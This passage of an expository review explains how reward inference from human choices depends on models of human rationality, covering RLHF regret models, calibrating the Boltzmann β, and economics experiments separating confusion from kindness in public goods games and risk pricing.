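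Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they want to change how people express a reward without changing the reward itself. This can be enough for inference. An algorithm that assumes people compare totals will interpret their answers correctly if they do compare totals, whatever their reason. A survey designer does something similar by telling respondents what "household income" includes.

This defence works only if people still draw on the reward that the algorithm is trying to find. When the researchers showed a segment's total, they calculated it from the true payoffs, so someone who picked the larger figure added no information about the reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present this experiment as a proof of concept for that reason. But people may not follow such figures blindly. In a small study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared robot movements with the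 total reward shown above each one. In one kind of comparison, most of them chose the movement with the lower total because the other one looked clumsy or indirect.

Training and wording are more practical because they don't require anyone to know the reward in advance. But even the participants in the spaceship game first learned its payoffs, so they had dollar figures to add up, which people judging by their own values usually don't. In the delivery game, the experimenters can confirm that training left the reward unchanged because they supplied it. Without a known reward, an observer who sees answers shift after training can't tell whether people have changed what they want or how they report it.

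Closer agreement with a model also didn't guarantee a better estimate of the reward. After training in totals, the partial-return model predicted 75.5% of judgements instead of 53.7%, yet the recovered reward led to worse driving than the one from the control group. The researchers attribute this to some rewards being hard to tell apart under the model. In the spaceship game, training in regret didn't change how well people fitted the model, but the recovered reward led to good driving more often.

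### Judges who expect imperfect driving

Regret compares a segment with perfect driving, and it values the van's positions before and after the segment by assuming perfect driving from there. A van that stops with the destination on one side and a sheep on the other is worth $50 with a perfect driver, but nothing on average if the driver turns left or right at random. A judge who doubts the driver could reasonably prefer a van that is further from the destination but safe.

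*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) builds on this point and reports a study in which people's beliefs about an agent's abilities affected their preferences. It also argues that judges should not assume perfect behaviour, because their answers will train an agent that may remain imperfect. The best standard is close to what the agent could achieve after training. Marklund and Van Roy had proposed a related model in 2024, which adds the future reward that the judge expects to a segment's total, whether or not that expectation is correct. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left this model for future work, so nobody knows whether it would have predicted the delivery judgements better than regret.

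*SP3O* (2026) objects that the regret model requires people to know or estimate how much worse each move is than the best one. It proposes a model between the two, which accounts for future reward but assumes people know less.

For language models, the choice between total reward and regret has mattered less so far, because people usually compare complete answers. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the choice matters for long chains of reasoning. Someone judging unfinished reasoning imagines how it will continue, so two people who imagine different endings can disagree about the same steps.

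*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested its method on simulated human judgements, which it based on regret because Knox and colleagues had found in 2022 that regret predicts real judgements better. Such simulated judges always know the best route and never doubt the driver, so a method that learns well from them may learn less from people.

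## Measuring rationality on a known reward

The earlier experiments used known payoffs to check a rationality model, but a researcher can also use known payoffs to fit one. First, a person pursues a reward that the researcher has set, and the researcher fits the model to the person's choices. Then the person pursues a reward that the researcher doesn't know, and the researcher infers it while holding the fitted model fixed. This avoids learning the reward and the model from the same behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann proved impossible, but the fitted model must still describe the person's choices in the second stage.

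With two options and the Boltzmann model, the first stage is the calculation that gave a β of 0.5 per penny for the person who picked the better-paid option 88% of the time. Suppose she then chooses repeatedly between two mugs, with no payment, and picks the blue one over the red one 73% of the time. Since ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1, a β of 0.5 implies that the blue mug is worth 1/0.5 = 2 pence more to her. But she may find mugs harder to compare than sums of money. If her β for mugs is 0.25, the difference is 4 pence.

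### What a wrong β does

This mistake halves every inferred difference. If she picked the blue mug over a green one 88% of the time, the researcher would infer a difference of 4 pence instead of 8. The mugs stay in the right order, so an assistant that only has to choose a mug for her will choose correctly. But an assistant that also has to consider the mugs' prices can choose wrongly. If the blue mug costs 3 pence more than the red one, the assistant should buy the blue one, but with the wrong β it won't.

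The order can also go wrong when the researcher combines several types of feedback. Suppose the participant compares the blue and red mugs by clicking on pictures, where her β really is 0.5. She then chooses between a white mug and the red one by steering a robot arm towards the one she wants. The arm is hard to control, so her β is only 0.25.

| Choice | Rate | Inferred advantage over red, if β is 0.5 | True advantage over red |
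|---|---|---|---|
| Blue over red, by clicking | 73% | 2 pence | 2 pence |
| White over red, by steering | 68% | 1.5 pence | 3 pence |

A researcher who uses 0.5 for both concludes that she likes the blue mug best, when in fact she prefers the white one.

A wrong β does a different kind of harm when the researcher already knows the difference in value between two options. Suppose one of two mugs is worth 2 pence more to her, but the assistant doesn't know which. With a β of 0.25, she picks the better mug 62% of the time, so in a run of five choices she will pick the worse one more often in 28% of cases. If she picks a striped mug three times and a plain one twice, the probability that she prefers the striped mug is 62% with the correct β, but 88% with a β of 1. Suppose the assistant can also ask her, which inconveniences her as much as losing half a penny. At 62%, guessing loses 0.76 pence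 on average, so the assistant should ask. At 88%, guessing seems to lose only 0.24 pence, so an assistant that overestimates β will guess when it should ask.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) recommend underestimating the rationality level β when a good estimate isn't available. They show that if somebody makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under her true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If she never makes mistakes, her true reward fits her choices as well as any other, whatever the assumed β. In their simulations, overestimating β led to poor behaviour under the inferred reward, while underestimating it did little harm.

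That advice works less well for measuring a reward than for acting on one. When Ghosal and colleagues compared the inferred reward values with the true ones, underestimating β increased the error. They attribute this to rewards that have different values but lead to the same behaviour. An assistant that has to weigh the inferred reward against a price would still need the right values.

A similar argument applies to what a person is able to do. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) gives the example of somebody who steers a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee and can't help spilling most of it. A robot that assumes she could have kept the cup upright concludes that she wanted to spill. If it compares her movement only with similar or simpler ones, most of which spill more, it can work out that she was trying to keep the cup upright. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that if a person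 always makes the best movement available to her, a robot that overestimates her abilities can become certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates them at worst learns nothing. When the reward is known, a researcher doesn't have to guess her abilities, because he can ask her to keep the cup upright and see how much she spills.

### Seven people steering a dot

Ghosal and colleagues tried the two-stage method on seven people, who moved a dot across a ten-by-ten grid of tiles in four colours. The screen showed how many points each colour was worth. Reaching the bottom-right corner earned 250 points, and each round lasted at most 25 steps. For each of five sets of tile values, every participant gave five demonstrations by steering the dot and five comparisons by saying which of two recorded paths was better.

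The researchers made the steering difficult. The dot moved six times a second and kept sliding in its last direction if the participant pressed nothing. The comparisons had no time limit, and the screen listed how long each path had spent on each colour. β should therefore be lower for demonstrations than for comparisons.

To test the method, the researchers treated one set of tile values at a time as unknown. They fitted β to the participant's feedback on the other four sets, separately for demonstrations and comparisons, and used the fitted β to infer the fifth. As a baseline, they repeated the inference with β set to 1, a common default. They scored each inferred reward by how much a player following it would lose, on a scale where 0 is the best possible play and 1 is no better than random movement.

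With demonstrations, the fitted β gave significantly better results than the default (p = 0.02). With comparisons, the difference was not significant (p = 0.34), because participants answered nearly perfectly and there was little error to model. The evidence for fitting was strongest when the algorithm could choose which type of feedback to use next (p = 0.0001).

In that last test, β also determines whether it is better to ask for a demonstration or a comparison. A demonstration is a choice among a huge number of paths, so it can reveal a lot about what a person wants if she can carry out the path she intends. If she struggles with the controls, most of her paths will reveal little. A comparison can limit her to two paths chosen so that her preference between them is informative. In simulations, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when β was low, even if the same β applied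 to both. A robot that overestimates people's β for demonstrations will keep asking for them when it would learn more from comparisons.

The study had only seven participants, and its p-values are probably too low because the test treats all 35 trials as independent, although each participant supplied five. The paper does not report the β values fitted to each participant, so it is unclear how much β differed between the two types of feedback, or how much one person's β changed with the tile values. Participants earned $20 an hour whatever they scored, so only the instructions gave them the goal, as in the delivery game.

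Both stages also took place in the same game, in one session. The study therefore tests whether β carries over from one set of points to another, which is a much weaker test than whether it carries over to something people want for themselves. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on being able to get people to pursue a known reward. They cite work by Schrum and colleagues in a driving simulator, where this kind of calibration worked well, but expect it to be difficult elsewhere.

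### Errors that no β can describe

Some errors consistently favour one kind of option. If a game pays out all winnings at the end of the session, a penny won in a late round is worth as much as one won in an early round, but a shortsighted player might give later rounds only half their weight. Offered 4 pence in this round or 6 pence in a later one, she acts as if the choice were between 4 and 3 pence. With a β of 0.5, she takes the 4 pence 62% of the time.

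Now suppose that the researcher doesn't know what the two options are worth to her. She chooses the immediate option 62% of the time, so he infers that it is worth 1 penny more than the other, when it is really worth 2 pence less. Changing β doesn't help, because any positive β implies that the immediate option is worth more.

The first stage reveals this bias only if it includes delayed payments. If every payment came in the current round, the player would look like a perfect Boltzmann chooser with a β of 0.5. A second payoff scheme with delayed payments would expose the bias, and the researcher could then fit both β and the weight on later rounds. But two parameters can fit almost any two choice rates, so a good fit would not show that the model is right. To test it, the researcher needs a third scheme that they did not use for fitting. For example, if the player chooses between 2 pence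 now and 8 pence later, the fitted model predicts that she will take the 2 pence 27% of the time. If she takes it half the time, a fixed weight on later rounds does not describe her choices.

Good predictions don't guarantee good inferences, so the researcher should also hide the third scheme's payoffs and try to infer them, as Ghosal and colleagues did with their fifth set of tile values.

Ghosal and colleagues fitted β in the same way to simulated players with known biases, which gives some idea of which biases a fitted β can account for. For shortsighted players, the best-fitting β hardly changed from one reward to another, and fitting it gave better results than using the default of 1. For optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes, the best-fitting β varied more between rewards, and fitting it did not help. A researcher who had calibrated an optimist on only one payoff scheme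 could not have detected this.

The Boltzmann model can infer rewards poorly even when β is stable. For extremely shortsighted players, β was stable and the model could match their behaviour closely, but the inferred rewards were worse than those from a correct model of the bias. This happened because all the candidate rewards explained the behaviour about equally well. In another simulation, the player was both shortsighted and drawn to the largest single reward on a path. Using the default β lost 37% of the possible gain over random play, compared with 11% for the fitted β and 5% for the correct model of the bias.

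Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, also used simulated players but reached a less favourable conclusion about the Boltzmann model. Treating players with other biases as Boltzmann choosers could produce worse inferences than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the starting beliefs. In one of their grids, a small reward lies near the player and another lies further away. A player who plans only a few steps ahead doesn't notice the distant reward and goes to the near one. Under the Boltzmann model, this choice is evidence that the distant reward isn't much better.

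The two sets of simulations may conflict less than they seem to. Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10, whereas Ghosal and colleagues fitted it. At a β of 0, a player's behaviour doesn't change the starting beliefs, so a researcher who finds the player's choices hard to explain can lower β to limit the harm. Part of the harm that Chan and colleagues found probably came from overconfidence.

They also found that a bias can be useful to an observer who models it correctly. In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into traffic, and the observer had to work out which of four rewards its driver was pursuing. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead did much the same thing under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. An observer who knew how far ahead they planned gained about half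 the information needed to identify the reward. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength still inferred the reward better than one who assumed Boltzmann choice.

Chan and colleagues say they used simulated players because they can't choose which bias a real person has and would have no independent record of what that person wanted. Paying people to pursue a known reward solves the second problem but not the first. Paid participants still bring their own mixture of biases, and nobody can check a fitted bias against the true one. A researcher can only check whether inference using the fitted bias recovers payoffs that were held back.

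### Learning the errors from examples

A researcher who picks a bias from a list, such as shortsightedness or optimism, may pick the wrong one. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the bias from data instead. They used tasks with known rewards to train a neural network to predict the demonstrator's behaviour from a map and a reward. They then held the network fixed and searched for the reward that best explained the behaviour in a new task. A second version did not use known rewards and instead started by assuming that the demonstrator was close to optimal.

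The slides *On the Feasibility of Learning Human Biases for Reward Inference* trace part of the motivation to an objection by Paul Christiano. If a learner treats people's mistakes as noise, it doesn't find out how they went wrong and can't do better than they did. If it learned a person's typical mistakes, it could correct for them.

The results were mixed, and all came from simulated demonstrators. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the network's planning was less accurate than an exact calculation, and the resulting loss outweighed the gain from learning the bias. Chan and colleagues give the same reason for describing the benefit over the Boltzmann model as very limited. A network also has far more parameters than the Boltzmann model's single β, so fitting it probably takes more examples with known rewards than one person could supply in a paid session.

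Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, learned to model a narrower kind of error. They assumed that people plan sensibly but may be wrong about how their actions affect the world. Suppose a player has to land a spacecraft on a pad 10 metres to the right by setting the number of thruster bursts in advance. She believes each burst moves the craft 2 metres, so she sets five. But each burst moves it 3 metres, so she lands 5 metres past the pad. An observer who assumes she knows the correct physics will infer that she was aiming for a spot 15 metres away.

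If the observer knows where the pad is, he can instead infer from her five bursts that she mistakenly expects each burst to move the craft 2 metres. When she sets four bursts in a new round with a hidden pad, the observer can then infer that she is aiming 8 metres to the right. A computer could also help her by making each burst move the craft the 2 metres she expects.

Reddy and colleagues report that their method modelled people's intentions more accurately. They used simulated players to test whether it could infer an unknown reward, and 12 people to test its assistance in a game called Lunar Lander. Better landings are good evidence that the method captured something about how the players understood the controls, but an assistant could improve their landings without recovering a reward.

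### How accurate the model has to be

No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging and one encouraging result about this.

They measure the error in a model by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's behaviour, here called K. To calculate it, one takes the logarithm of the true probability of each action divided by the model's probability, and averages over the actions the person takes. An exact model has a K of 0. In the mug example, the true difference was 4 pence and the true β was 0.25, so she picked the blue mug 73% of the time. For the same difference, a model with a β of 0.5 predicts 88%. Then

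K = 0.73 · ln(0.73/0.88) + 0.27 · ln(0.27/0.12) ≈ 0.08.

The discouraging result applies to tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as turning a dial. For any model and any finite record of behaviour, Hong and colleagues can describe a person who is arbitrarily close to the model but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. Suppose the record contains one action, in which a person turned a dial all the way up. She may like low settings but be strongly attracted to a tiny interval at the very top of the dial, in which case the obvious inference, that she likes high settings, would be wrong. Because the interval is narrow, the attraction adds almost nothing to K. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely, since the attraction has to fall exactly on the actions in the record.

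For the encouraging result, they assume that the probabilities of actions respond to the reward in a regular way, a condition called strong log-concavity. As an informal illustration, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never bring her back to vanilla. The average squared error in the inferred reward is then at most

2K / c,

where c measures how sharply the choice probabilities respond to the reward.

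With a large record of behaviour, each possible reward can be scored by how surprising the person's actions would be if she had that reward and followed the model, measured as the average negative logarithm of their probabilities. The true reward scores K above the lowest score any model could achieve. The inferred reward has the lowest score this model can achieve, so the two scores differ by at most K. Log-concavity means that the score rises by at least c/2 times the squared distance from the inferred reward, so the true reward can't be further away than √(2K/c).

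For the mugs, c is β² · p · (1 − p), where β is the assumed value and p is the choice rate that the model predicts. At a difference of 4 pence, c is 0.25 · 0.88 · 0.12, or about 0.026, and it is larger at smaller differences. The error can therefore be at most √(2 · 0.083/0.026), or about 2.5 pence. The actual error was 2 pence.

The guarantee weakens when c is small, which can happen without contrived quirks. Suppose one mug is worth 20 pence more to her than another, her true β is 0.5, and she presses the wrong button in 1% of rounds. She picks the better mug about 99% of the time, and the Boltzmann model infers a difference of 9.2 pence. K is only 0.04, half of what it was before, but the error is almost 11 pence. When the difference is this large, the model predicts a choice rate near 100% whatever its exact size, so rare slips have a large effect on the estimate. Experimenters can reduce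 the problem by offering options that are close in value.

Log-concavity can also fail altogether. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move if a certain reward is low or high, but not if it is in between. If a person goes up, the reward could therefore be either low or high.

In simulations by Hong and colleagues, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily as the model of the demonstrator improved. The simulated demonstrators were shortsighted, had wrong beliefs about the physics, or were still learning the game. The researchers then had ten people from AI research groups at Berkeley play Lunar Lander. The reward to be inferred was the position of the landing pad, which the researchers knew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways.

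The researchers trained a program to imitate all ten people and applied reward inference to its play instead of theirs. They built a series of models by mixing near-perfect play with the imitation program in different proportions. The more of the program a model contained, the more accurately it located the pad, and no small error in a model caused a large error in the inferred position.

This is weak evidence about real models of human error. The program combines the behaviour of ten people who may have made different mistakes, and the models were improved by mixing in a copy of the behaviour they had to explain. A researcher with a new theory of human error has no such copy, and the theory could get better at predicting behaviour without getting better at inferring the reward.

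### Known payoffs in recent work

Researchers behind two methods from 2026 still relied on simulation for the decisive check. In *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026) propose a new way of calculating reward from the features of a place, such as its distance from various objects. They tested it in a simulated grid with a known reward and on 26 recorded walks through a ceramics gallery in Los Angeles. They could measure how well somebody would do by following the recovered reward in the grid, but could only compare predicted walks with real ones in the gallery, because nobody knows what reward the visitors were pursuing.

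Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, infer rewards from imperfect demonstrators without a formula for how people err. Their method takes as given an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible total. It keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator is within her limit. The abstract describes tests in grid worlds and on fine-tuning a language model, but none with people working towards known payoffs.

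Those limits are inputs to the method, and a payoff scheme is one way to get them. If a participant could have earned $10 but earned $8, she fell short by a fifth. Before using that figure as a limit for an unknown reward, a researcher would want to check how much it varies across several payoff schemes, as with β.

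## Separating mistakes from preferences

A participant who earns $8 when she could have earned $10 may have made mistakes, or she may have given up $2 for something she wanted more, such as the enjoyment of winning an auction. Two lines of experiment, one on generosity in games where giving costs money and the other on attitudes to risk, try to tell these cases apart. In both, researchers guess which unpaid motive might be at work and change the task so that participants can no longer satisfy that motive, while keeping the task about as hard as before. Any of the original behaviour that persists is presumably error.

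### Giving away tokens

In a typical public goods game, each of four players receives some tokens and decides how many to keep and how many to put into a shared pot. A kept token is worth 1 to its owner, while a token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, including the one who gave it. Giving a token therefore costs the giver 0.6 and brings the other three a total of 1.2. The group does best if everyone gives everything, but each player earns most by giving nothing, whatever the others do. Yet *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (Andreoni, 1995) reports that players in ten-round games usually start by giving about half of their tokens and still give 15 to 25% at the end.

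Suppose a player has one token per round and gives it away in 40% of rounds. If she wants only money, the Boltzmann model requires β · (−0.6) = ln(0.40/0.60), so β is about 0.7 per token and she is a very noisy chooser. But she may also care about the others. If she counts their gains at w times her own, giving is worth

1.2w − 0.6

to her, and it pays if w is at least 0.5. A much more careful player, with a β of 5, would also give in 40% of rounds if w were 0.43.

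If she gave in 60% of rounds, no positive β would explain her choices on the assumption that she wants only money. An analyst would have to conclude that she cares about the others, but this could also be wrong, because she may have misread the rules and thought that giving earned her money.

Changing the payoffs helps with part of this problem. If the experimenter doubles what the others receive from each token and leaves the giver's cost at 0.6, the noisy player who wants only money should still give in 40% of rounds, while the careful player with a w of 0.43 should now give in about 90%. Goeree et al. (2002) estimated such weights, which they call altruism coefficients. But a player who has misread the rules may also give more when the numbers on her screen get bigger. Goeree et al. list confusion and error among the plausible reasons for giving, alongside altruism and reciprocity.

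### Paying players by rank

Andreoni tried to remove the reasons for kindness. He had 120 economics students play ten rounds in groups of five, which changed every round. Each student got 60 tokens per round. Each token earned its owner 1 cent if kept, or everyone in the group half a cent if put in a shared pot.

Forty students played this ordinary game. Another 40 made the same decisions, but their pay depended on how their earnings ranked within the group, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 cents for the lowest. Giving nothing was still the best way to rank first, but the group's total pay was now fixed, so giving could not make the group better off. The remaining 40 saw their rank after each round but received their ordinary earnings, so Andreoni could separate the effect of seeing one's rank from the effect of being paid for it.

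| Condition | Share of tokens given | Share of players giving anything, average round |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 44.1% | 72.3% |
| Ordinary pay, rank shown | 22.8% | 56.8% |
| Pay by rank | 12.6% | 25.5% |

Andreoni attributes the giving that remained when players were paid by rank to confusion, and the difference in giving between the two conditions that showed ranks to kindness. Showing ranks without paying by them also reduced giving, but the reason is unclear because the information could have cleared up confusion or made players think about finishing first. Based on the number of players who gave anything, he estimates that kindness accounts for 43 to 67% of cooperation and confusion for the rest, which he summarizes as about half each.

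Counting tokens instead of players increases the uncertainty. By the same subtraction, kindness accounts for at least 23% of the tokens given in the ordinary game and confusion for at least 28%, which leaves almost half that could be due to either.

Confusion accounted for 81% of cooperating players in the first round, but only 27% in the fifth and 14% in the last. Kindness grew over the first half of the game and then declined. Andreoni suggests that many players learned that giving cost them money, went on giving in the hope that others would too, and stopped when they were disappointed.

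Andreoni's method probably overstates confusion, because pay by rank is harder to understand than ordinary pay and does not rule out all kindness. One student paid by rank gave nothing for the first half of the game and then gave everything, to "give others a chance". In the estimates, his giving counts as confusion. Andreoni had designed this condition to make money the only sensible goal, but an IRL method that took money as this student's known reward would have treated his generosity as error.

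The position of the best choice also matters. When a player earns most by giving nothing, she can err only by giving too much, so errors raise average giving and look like kindness. When the best choice lies in the middle of the range, errors in both directions can hide kindness. Andreoni describes an earlier experiment of his with two versions of such a game, one of which taxed the players and put the tax into the public good. Players who cared only about money would have cut their own giving to offset the tax. Giving in each version was statistically consistent with this prediction, but the two versions differed significantly from each other, as expected if players got some satisfaction from giving. A researcher who had run only one version could have concluded that players cared only about money.

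### Playing with computers

*Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (Houser and Kurzban, 2002) compared people playing with each other to people playing with computers. Twenty University of Arizona students played an ordinary ten-round public goods game in groups of four, with 50 tokens per round. Each token given to the group earned every player half a cent. Another 32 participants each played with three computers. The instructions told them that the computers followed a fixed plan and would not react to their choices. Before each decision, the screen showed how much the computers would give in that round.

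Students gave 52.8% of their tokens when they played with people and 28.6% when they played with computers. Since a gift to a computer benefits nobody in the game, Houser and Kurzban attribute it to confusion. On that assumption, confusion accounts for 54% of the giving in the game with people. One student explained afterwards, "I received a larger payoff by investing in the group exchange", which is false under the game's payoff rules.

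Houser and Kurzban acknowledge that some students may have given tokens to save the experimenter money or to avoid looking greedy, which would make the estimate of confusion too high. Other features of the design could make it too low. Showing the computers' contributions in advance may have made it easier to see that giving didn't pay, so students with human partners may have been more confused than those with computer partners. Andreoni's method is biased towards finding confusion and this one against it, yet both put it at about half.

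The two studies give different explanations for why giving declines. In Houser and Kurzban's experiment, giving fell from 46% in the first round to 14% in the last when students played with computers, but only from 62% to 51% when they played with people. The gap grew from 16 to 37 percentage points, so if confusion was the same in both conditions, kindness grew during the game and falling confusion explains the whole decline. Andreoni thought disappointed kindness explained the later part of the decline. The groups in his experiment changed every round, whereas Houser and Kurzban's stayed together, which may have helped people keep cooperating. But if students with human partners took longer to understand the game, some of the 37-point gap is also due to confusion.

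Even when we know how much giving is due to confusion, our estimate of how much players care about each other depends on how we model that confusion. In Houser and Kurzban's game, giving a token costs a player half a cent and brings the other three players a total of 1.5 cents, so she prefers to give if she values their gains at more than a third of her own. Suppose an analyst treats each token as a separate Boltzmann choice. Players with human partners gave slightly more than half of their tokens, so he infers a weight slightly above a third, whatever positive β he assumes, and concludes that the average player would rather give a token than keep it. Another analyst might assume that confused players give away 28.6% of all tokens without regard to payoffs. Of the remaining 71.4%, players gave about a third (24.2% of all tokens). Because this is less than half, he infers a weight below a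 third and concludes that the average player would rather keep a token.

### Are the inferred intentions confusion?

Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026) applied IRL to data of this kind in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Linear Public Good Games*. They pooled 50,390 decisions by 2,938 participants from published experiments with games of 7 to 30 rounds. First, they grouped players by the shape of their giving over time, so that two players who suddenly stopped giving would land in the same group even if one stopped in round 3 and the other in round 7.

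The researchers then fitted a model in which each player has several hidden reward functions, called intentions, and pursues one at a time. Each reward depends on how much the player gives and how much the others gave on average. The model estimates the probability that she was pursuing each intention in each round, and how often she switches. They settled on two intentions, one to cooperate and one to defect.

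Some of the groups were familiar, such as people who give almost nothing throughout and people who give almost everything. The new group, Switchers, makes up 21.4% of participants, and its members often go back and forth between giving a lot and giving little. Earlier researchers tended to label players who fitted no known type "confused" or "other". Hausladen and colleagues think that Switchers are actively trying out strategies, and they recommend patience because Switchers often return to cooperating.

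Confusion could explain the Switchers' behavior at least as well. A player might toss a coin each round to decide whether to give a lot or a little. The two-intention model can describe her as switching intentions with a probability of 50% each round. At that rate, her current intention doesn't help predict her next one, so the model is only labeling random choices as intentions. The Switchers' estimated switching rates were between 39 and 48%. They also responded less to what others gave, with a correlation of 0.14 compared with 0.41 for other players.

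The paper's account of this is mixed. Its main text says that the frequent switching indicates neither noise nor gradual learning. But the model predicted Switchers' choices in ten-round games much less well than those of consistent free riders, and the supplement attributes such differences to "decision noise". The evidence for two intentions is also mixed. Adding a second intention improved predictions of held-out data more than adding a third did. But it also raised the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalises extra parameters and is normally better when lower, so by that score alone one intention would have been enough.

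Switchers made up 41% of players in seven-round games, 34% in ten-round games, 10% in twenty-round games and none in thirty-round games. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that players start out uncertain about their strategy and settle on one as they gain experience. The decline would also fit confusion, which faded with experience in both earlier studies. But the comparison is loose because the seven-round games had groups of 10 to 100 people and most of the longer games had groups of 3 to 5.

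The same method could be applied to people playing with computers, as in Houser and Kurzban's experiment. If it still found players with an intention to cooperate, that intention could hardly be a concern for the other players' earnings. The pooled data come from games among people, where the payoff scheme cannot rule out such a concern. Research in economics has not settled whether cooperation comes from confusion or social preferences. Hausladen and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Burton-Chellew and colleagues that attributes it to confusion, and a 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues that disputes this.

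### Pricing gambles without the risk

Risk raises the same problem for a single person. Suppose she prices a 10% chance of $25 at $5 and a 90% chance of $25 at $18. On average, the gambles pay $2.50 and $22.50. If she values a sum x at x^θ, as in the auction model with risk aversion, no single θ fits both prices. The first implies a θ of 1.4, which means she likes risk, and the second implies a θ of 0.3, which means she strongly dislikes it.

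Many people price gambles this way. They overvalue unlikely gains and undervalue likely ones, and their apparent attitude to risk reverses for losses. Economists call this the fourfold pattern. The standard explanation is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. They also give losses more weight than equal gains (loss aversion). An analyst could treat both tendencies as part of a person's preferences and fit her prices well. But if the prices are mistakes, an assistant that relied on this analysis could pay $4 of her money for the 10% gamble and lose her $1.50 on average.

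Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested whether the pattern persisted without risk. He described each gamble as a set of 100 boxes. For the 90% gamble, 90 boxes contained $25 and 10 were empty, and a participant received the contents of one box picked at random. He then offered what he calls a mirror, which has the same boxes but pays the average of all 100. The mirror of the 90% gamble pays $22.50 for certain, so anyone who wants more money should price it at $22.50, regardless of how they feel about risk.

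In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 gambles and their 12 mirrors. Some valued all the gambles first, and others valued all the mirrors first. For most gambles and mirrors, participants chose repeatedly between the boxes and a fixed sum that rose in steps of $1, and the point at which they switched to the fixed sum gave their price. Everyone received $6 and had a 20% chance of an additional payment based on one randomly selected choice.

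Two of the tasks measured loss aversion. In one, participants chose between nothing and an even chance of losing $10 or winning X, with X rising down the list. People typically wanted X to be 1.5 to 2 times the possible loss before accepting. The mirror of this gamble pays (X − 10)/2 for certain, so everyone should accept it once X is above $10. Someone who turns it down at an X of $14 gives up a guaranteed $2.

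The participants priced the mirrors much as they priced the gambles. Oprea also ran a version with 113 university students and five times the stakes. The table shows each tendency's strength in the mirrors as a percentage of its strength in the gambles.

| | Online participants | Students, higher stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold pattern | 97% | 82% |
| Loss aversion | 80% | 54% |

The fourfold pattern was also substantially weaker overall among the students, in both gambles and mirrors. Higher pay may have made them more careful, but they also had more thorough training and were probably better at mathematics, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pay.

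Online participants who showed the two tendencies more strongly in the gambles also tended to show them more strongly in the mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. Oprea classified 82% as showing them in the mirrors and just 14% as showing them only in the gambles, as a theory of risk preferences would predict. Making the arithmetic easier by using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference. Oprea suggests that people avoid the effort of setting up the problem and settle for a rough guess. He claims that these prices are a poor way to learn people's risk preferences, but not that people have none.

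### Did people understand the mirrors?

Critics who reanalysed the data attribute the match between mirrors and gambles to a confusing experiment. Three quarters of the participants had answered at least one comprehension question wrongly, and the critics argue that the match came from this group. They also report that this group chose a plainly worse option 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies. Data Colada, a blog about behavioural research, has also covered their objection.

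Misunderstanding could produce the match in two ways. Someone who thinks that a mirror pays out one random box will price it as a gamble, so her price will still reflect her attitude to risk, the motive Oprea meant to remove. Other participants may have answered more or less at random. Suppose two thirds of people price every mirror correctly and the rest pick an amount at random between $0 and $25. The average price of the $2.50 mirror will be $5.83, and that of the $22.50 mirror will be $19.17. These averages show the fourfold pattern for gains, although nobody has distorted a probability. The errors do not cancel out because each right answer is close to an end of the scale, much like giving nothing in the public goods game.

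Oprea himself mentions this kind of noise as a possible source of the fourfold pattern, so the dispute is partly about where the noise comes from. Errors caused by the mirrors' unfamiliar payoff rule would be little evidence about ordinary gambles, but if people erred because it is hard to combine amounts and proportions into a price, they probably made similar errors with the gambles.

In his reply, Oprea argues that his findings are still valid. He points out that people who made more of these errors in the mirrors also showed more of the pattern in the gambles, and that this correlation is about as strong among participants who answered every comprehension question correctly. This is good evidence that misreading doesn't explain everything. But the correlation doesn't show how much of the pattern is error. If everyone's price for a gamble were off by four times as much as their price for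 its mirror, the correlation would be perfect, but the errors seen in mirrors would account for only a quarter of the pattern in gambles.

The paper also cites a follow-up experiment by Ferdinand Vieider, in which people chose between two options instead of filling in a price list. They chose between mirrors almost exactly as they chose between gambles. This makes it less likely that the price lists produced the result, but it does not by itself show that people understood how mirrors pay. The experiment was not designed to answer the criticism, which came later.

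Another test would be to tell people the average. Oprea expects that this would largely correct the prices people give for mirrors, where the average is the correct price. For gambles, he cites several studies in which showing people the average made little difference. This is also what we would expect if the pattern reflects preferences. Oprea's explanation is that people who know a gamble's average still have to work out how much the risk matters to them, and may continue to guess. The two explanations are hard to separate with gambles because nobody has an independent record of how much the risk should matter to a given person.

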